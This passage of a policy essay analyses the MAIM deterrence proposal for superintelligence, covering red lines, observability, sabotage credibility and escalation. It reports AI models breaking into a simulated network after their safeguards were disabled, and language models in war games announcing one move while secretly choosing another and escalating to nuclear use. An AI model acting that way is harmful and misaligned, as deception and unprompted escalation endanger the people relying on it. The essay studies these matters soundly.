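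Mueller answers that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that wrongly expects its rival to neutralise its nuclear weapons may still attack to prevent this. MAIM could therefore still be right that states will feel threatened, but their behaviour becomes harder to predict. Chinese leaders might be content to let America reach artificial general intelligence first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use, in which case sabotage would be counterproductive. Mueller also advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military value of advanced AI to a nervous rival. That advice is in tension with MAIM, which works only if both governments take the danger seriously enough to make threats and believe them.

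Wildeford and Delaney doubt that any country will gain a large enough lead to dominate the others. They put China only about six months behind the United States, with capabilities advancing at a manageable pace, and they expect China could steal an American model if it fell further back. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a recursion could turn a short lead into a large one. They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the possibility of doing a decade's worth of research in a year. At that speed, a country that began its recursion six months before its rival would be five years of ordinary progress ahead when the rival began, and at a decade a month it would be 60 years ahead.

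That is a lead in research, however. Fearon stresses that even a brilliant weapon design still requires factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree before it can be used. The longer this takes, the more time a rival has to catch up, steal the model or strengthen its deterrent. A short lead could become decisive if research speeds up enormously and its results reach the battlefield quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja make a good case that research could speed up that much, but say much less about how quickly its results would reach the battlefield.

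### Knowing when to act

Even a state convinced of the danger needs to know when to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues propose the intelligence recursion as the main red line. Abecassis objects that this line comes very late, leaving little room for error between permitted work and disaster. AI systems also take over research gradually, so a developer can approach full automation without taking any single step that would justify an attack. Even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will do, which makes it harder still for a foreign government to judge when to act.

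In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). It had seen no significant acceleration in its own progress. In November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, as reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are compatible if he meant AI that helps human researchers, which the MAIM paper distinguishes from fully autonomous recursion. Google had not reached full autonomy by that definition, but a foreign intelligence service would have to decide whether to worry when the human share fell to 50 per cent, to 10 per cent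 or only when it reached zero. That share may also be a poor measure of human control, since a few human decisions can direct a great deal of automated work.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not require a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Mueller argues that vagueness can help because an opponent who knows exactly where the line is can safely walk right up to it. The comparison with the power grid is weak, though. A state can easily avoid blacking out another country, and may never have wanted to. AI companies use AI in their research every day, and could stay well clear of an uncertain line only by giving up work they consider normal and valuable.

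Analysts also disagree about how much warning a recursion would give. Abecassis thinks it might go too fast for rivals to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have a recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. But rivals could use only the time left after they noticed the recursion. If recognising it took four months and the whole process took six, a state would have two months to try milder measures before considering a strike.

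The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could observe their rivals' AI progress well enough for MAIM to work. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, he argues that chips, computing power and datacenters are unreliable signs of progress because better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed far less infrastructure than its American counterparts. Development is also spread across many laboratories, and spying on them to check for danger looks much like spying to steal their work.

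Arnold worries that a state that misses a breakthrough may find itself dominated, and that one that misreads a harmless project may start a conflict. False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. If one large project in 20 were a secret recursion, and a spy agency caught 90 per cent of these but wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the others, about two alarms in three would be false. Each side might also be tempted to strike first, knowing that the other could strike on such evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence. They are right that abandoning MAIM would not make AI research easier to observe. Yet threatening to act on uncertain evidence gives governments more occasions to make these mistakes, so MAIM can reduce the overall danger only if it improves the evidence.

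The paper expects threats to help with this, because a state facing sabotage has an incentive to admit inspectors. Abecassis calls the reasoning circular, since a state needs transparency to know when a rival has crossed the line, but is supposed to get that transparency by threatening to attack when the rival crosses it. The state could instead threaten targets it can already see, including some unrelated to dangerous AI, but that starts to resemble blackmail. Espionage is a gentler way to begin, since a little information can support a limited demand, and the rival's answer reveals more. Hendrycks and Khoja describe something like this when they say that a rival who refuses all transparency has confirmed its hostile intentions. But a rival might also refuse in order to protect commercial or military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think this concern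 makes AI especially hard to inspect, because its civilian and military uses look so alike that inspectors would have to see almost everything.

Abecassis would move the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large datacenters. Governments can observe these more easily and would have more time to react. But such a line would also hold back useful AI, whereas MAIM is meant to let most development continue. Hendrycks and Khoja allow for earlier lines once inspections are in place.

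After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). An incident channel could help one government explain an accident before the other mistakes it for an attack. It would do more for MAIM if the two governments also used it to tell each other how much automation of AI research they would tolerate and what proof they would accept that a project had stayed within that limit.

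## Whether the sabotage threat is credible and where it could lead

MAIM works only if a state close to superintelligence would rather stop than risk sabotage, and its rival would rather sabotage the project than let the state finish it. Making the threat more frightening often makes it more dangerous for the rival to carry out.

### Whether the threat would stop a racing state

In the earlier example, a state whose project is sabotaged ends up slightly worse off than one that held back. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubt that there is even this small difference. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they object that a state loses essentially as much by halting its programme as by losing it to an attack. If so, the state has nothing extra to lose by trying and might as well do so.

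Let R be the value of racing undisturbed, Y the value of restraint, M the value of ending up sabotaged and q the chance of sabotage. Racing pays when

(1 − q)R + qM > Y.

In the earlier example, R = 0.8 and Y = 0.6. If Rehman and colleagues are right, M is also 0.6, and racing is the better choice unless sabotage is certain. If the attack also did wider damage and lowered M to 0.3, a 40 per cent chance of sabotage would be enough to deter the state from racing.

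Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that races anyway. Escalating interference slows the project, and the state has to spend money on protection instead of research. If it also refuses to negotiate, its rivals learn what it intends. But they may learn this too late, since the project will be better protected by then. Mazarr adds that a state that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks could use it to block an attack, which gives a threatened state a reason to hurry.

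Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that states tie sabotage to especially risky methods such as an intelligence recursion, which is a better answer to Rehman and colleagues. A state could then comply without giving up its whole programme. If a state that avoids a recursion keeps most of the benefits of AI, and so values that outcome at 0.75, a 25 per cent chance of sabotage is enough to deter it from a recursion even with M at 0.6. This works only if the rival can tell a recursion from ordinary research and leaves ordinary research alone.

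### Whether a rival would attack

The would-be saboteur has its own sums to do. Let parity be worth S to it, the other side's success L and war H. Let σ be the chance that sabotage works and h the chance that it leads to war, whether or not it works. Doing nothing is worth L. Attacking is worth (1 − h)[σS + (1 − σ)L] + hH, so the saboteur will attack only if

h < σ(S − L)/[σ(S − L) + L − H].

If sabotage is certain to work, this is the tolerable-risk formula from the theory of brinkmanship. With S = 0.6, L = 0.2 and H = 0, the saboteur would accept up to a 67 per cent risk of war. The limit falls to 50 per cent if sabotage has an even chance of working, and to 33 per cent if it has one chance in four. A state that doubts its sabotage will work should therefore be less willing to try it, and a rival that knows about those doubts has less to fear. Wildeford and Delaney make the same point without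 a formula.

The limit also depends on how bad losing the race would be (L). If a state expects its nuclear weapons to go on protecting it, L might be 0.5, and with an even chance of success it would accept at most a 9 per cent risk of war. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND paper quoted in the newsletter Import AI, finds an attack most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first. MAIM depends on leaders holding roughly these beliefs.

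### How well sabotage would work

Abecassis thinks sabotage would delay a project but not deny it success. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to the last sound version. Malware that destroys hardware would have to spread across different kinds of machines run by different organisations, and operators could limit the damage by switching off the power. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. (That is a share of machines, and it says little about the odds of disabling a datacenter.)

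Abecassis also draws on tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments and companies involved. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued at a slower pace. He had not seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stop AI development in any exercise, though he calls the sample limited. The simplest model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* has a similar outcome. It is a one-off prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although both would grow faster by cooperating. MAIM is supposed to restrain each side through fear of sabotage, but in these cases the sabotage happens and the race continues.

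If a sabotaged project loses a few months and then finishes first anyway, M could be 0.7. That is more than restraint is worth, so racing would be the better choice even if sabotage were certain. But a delay may be all the saboteur needs. If it is six months behind, delaying the leader by six months restores parity. This helps a state that fears domination more than one that fears loss of control, since the dangerous system is still built, only later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also expect deterrence to slow AI rather than halt it, argue that the extra time could still be valuable if researchers used it to make AI safer.

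The best reason to expect sabotage to do more than delay a project is that frontier training still depends on a few huge sites and a fragile supply of chips. Delaney adds in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that a saboteur could plant malicious code in a training run, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the victim unable to trust its own model with military work. Mazarr counters that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They are partly discussing different targets, and one leading project is much easier to disable than a national industry. But even a single project may become harder to disable if, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect, better algorithms, better chips and training spread over many sites eventually make giant datacenters unnecessary.

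AI is also changing the means of attack. In December 2026, the British AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The network had stronger security than the institute's previous simulations, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took a little over five hours and about $50 of computing. But the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

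These results make it more plausible that a state could get into a rival's systems cheaply. They don't show how the models would do against defenders who fight back, or whether an intruder could then do damage that took months to repair. Rivals would want to sabotage the most advanced project, but the state running it is also likely to have the best AI for defending it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that such a project could use so many AI systems to find and fix flaws that even well-funded government hackers would struggle. So even if cyber sabotage gets easier against most targets, it could get harder against the advanced AI projects that states would need to threaten under MAIM.

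### How an attack could become a war

Would-be saboteurs have to consider how the victim might retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same American threat as evidence that vague red lines can deter, but if the threat is as effective as they say, it also protects American datacenters from Chinese sabotage.

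Wildeford and Delaney sketch how the United States could resist MAIM by committing to massive retaliation, hardening its AI projects and hiding their progress. The threat to retaliate has a familiar weakness, because carrying it out would mean starting a ruinous war over a damaged datacenter. It could still discourage sabotage by raising h, the chance that events get out of hand.

Covert sabotage is less likely to provoke retaliation if the victim can't tell who did it. But the victim may guess wrong, and AI could make this more likely by imitating another country's methods. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, since it cannot compete in AI. If it did so while the United States was watching for a Chinese attack, the United States might retaliate against the wrong country. Secrecy also makes it harder to send a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja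 say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, yet they want to use early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A developer that mistakes sabotage for an equipment fault, or blames somebody else, won't understand the warning.

Abecassis expects states to move up the escalation ladder because sabotage is weak. If sabotage can only delay a project, and the prize is world dominance, states will also have to threaten things unrelated to AI. This moves MAIM from denial towards punishment, which strategists often consider less stable. Punishment makes racing less attractive by lowering M, but it also raises the risk of war for the state that inflicts it.

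The risk of war can deter because the racing state would suffer the war too. Suppose that both sides value war at 0, that the rival would certainly attack, and that the racing state gets 0.6 if sabotage succeeds, the same as if it had held back, and 0.8 if sabotage fails. If the attack leads to war with probability h, and sabotage otherwise succeeds with probability σ, racing is worth (1 − h)[0.6σ + 0.8(1 − σ)]. The threat works only if the risk of war is high enough to bring this below 0.6, but low enough that the rival is still willing to attack.

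| Chance that sabotage works (σ) | Lowest risk of war that deters the racing state | Highest risk of war the rival will accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 17% |

*Illustrative limits, with R = 0.8, Y = M = S = 0.6, L = 0.2 and H = 0.*

With these values, the threat can deter only if sabotage has a better than one-in-seven chance of working. If the chance is one in ten, no level of risk satisfies both conditions.

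MAIM is still a form of brinkmanship. The rival would choose to attack, but much of what the racing state fears is a war that neither side would choose. As with Schelling's speeding driver, the danger must be great enough to deter the racing state but small enough for the rival to accept, and no government can set it precisely. The racing state can also try to raise the danger beyond what the rival will accept by promising to retaliate, but that would make the crisis worse if the rival attacks anyway.

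Climbing the escalation ladder adds to the danger. Suppose a saboteur tries up to three times, stopping once it succeeds. If each attempt has a 25 per cent chance of success and a 20 per cent chance of starting a war, the saboteur has about a 39 per cent chance of stopping the project peacefully and the same chance of ending up at war. With the values in the table, it would still prefer this to doing nothing.

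The worst case may be one in which milder measures no longer work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if frontier projects become very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, MAIM would depend on missiles alone. A government that wrongly believed a datacenter was training a dangerous system might then fire on it. Mazarr quotes a warning about "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" from his earlier essay with Rehman and Mueller.

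### Evidence from simulated crises

No MAIM crisis has happened yet, so analysts have turned to games. In Intelligence Rising, a board game about the AI race, teams play governments and companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. This supports MAIM's claim that states would act, but it also suggests that the threat of action does not always deter the leader. However, players may be more willing to use force than real governments, because they do not face the consequences of a war.

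In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) replaced human players with three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash), which played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level moves, which included signals and threats as well as attacks. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

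Payne concludes that credibility can speed up a conflict, whereas the usual view is that believable threats make both sides careful. When Claude played itself, each side found the other highly credible, yet the match reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and was over by the seventh. This is thin evidence, because each model played itself only once. Both sides also found each other highly credible when GPT-5.2 played itself, but that match lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The two Geminis, which did not find each other credible, crossed the nuclear threshold on the first turn. Credibility itself seems to have mattered less than what the players were credibly committed to doing.

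The effect of deadlines may be more relevant to MAIM, since a government that expects its rival to complete a recursion within months faces something like a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games against the other models but won 75 per cent of those with a time limit, because it escalated sharply as defeat approached.

The simulation also occasionally replaced a player's nuclear-level move with a more severe one, and only that player knew it was an accident. GPT-5.2 twice ended up in an all-out nuclear war this way, once after choosing a final warning and once after choosing a more limited nuclear campaign.

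Human leaders might well behave differently. Under the rules, whichever side escalated further gained territory, and in some scenarios the players were told that their opportunity might not come again. Payne also cites earlier research in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. He suggests the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. The games are better evidence of what could go wrong if governments took advice from such models than of how often a threat of sabotage would lead to war.

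### One estimate of the odds

Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent, which he describes as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months.

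The 25 per cent is really the chance that there is a delay and the United States then retreats. The second step already includes the delay, so the probability of a delay alone, on Delaney's figures, is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent.

Delaney justifies multiplying the probabilities by treating the steps as largely independent. Conditional probabilities don't need that assumption, because each already takes account of the steps before it. The assumption would matter if he had judged each step in isolation. For example, the danger might be equally likely to look obvious or doubtful to both governments, with the three probabilities at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 if it looks obvious and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 if it looks doubtful. The averages match Delaney's figures, but the combined chance is 33 per cent. If an obvious danger instead made the Americans less willing to give up the prize, so that the third probability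 was 0.4 in the obvious case and 0.8 in the doubtful one, the combined chance would be 22 per cent. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the guesses.

A bigger problem is that the steps leave out MAIM's best outcome. Delaney notes that if the United States thought an attack and its own retreat were both very likely, it might do better not to race visibly. China would then have no reason to attack, and the second step would fail even though deterrence had worked. The 25 per cent is therefore a rough estimate of the chance that sabotage would force a retreat. The chance that MAIM restrains the United States in any way should be higher, but these figures cannot show by how much.

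### Alternatives to threatening sabotage

Some of MAIM's critics would try to make attacks pointless. Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy of April 2026 relies on a resilient American AI industry, and they also want the United States to develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces. They do not aim to win the race or slow it. In terms of the table above, cutting the chance that sabotage works from 0.5 to 0.1 would reduce the risk of war that a rival would accept from 50 per cent to 17 per cent. But resilience doesn't stop a state from building a system it can't control.

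Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, would add formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. He also calls for better intelligence on Chinese AI and enough investment to keep the United States from falling decisively behind. In his view, MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, since peace then depended on neither side being able to win by striking first, whereas MAIM keeps both sides ready to strike first.

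It rests on a forecast that superintelligence will emerge gradually and unevenly, so that no single advance lets one country dominate the other. If he is right, neither side has much reason to attack, and the promises should be easy to keep. He concedes that this could change if one side came to believe there was a single threshold beyond which it faced strategic defeat. A promise not to attack would then be hardest to keep when it mattered most. Staying level with China is also risky, because in the 2013 race model close rivals who know each other's capabilities have the most reason to cut corners.

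Abecassis would keep deterrence but draw the red line earlier, at chips or large datacenters. An early violation is less frightening, however, so a state will risk less to stop it. Suppose a state thinks a forbidden datacenter has an even chance of leading to its rival's dominance, and that otherwise parity will survive. Letting the rival go ahead is then worth 0.4 rather than 0.2. If sabotage has an even chance of working, the highest risk of war the state will accept falls from 50 per cent to 20 per cent. Early red lines would therefore need other support. Abecassis suggests combining threats with inducements and credible assurances that states will share the benefits of AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum propose verified agreements backed by measures such as severe economic sanctions, which a government could threaten over a chip factory more credibly than bombing.
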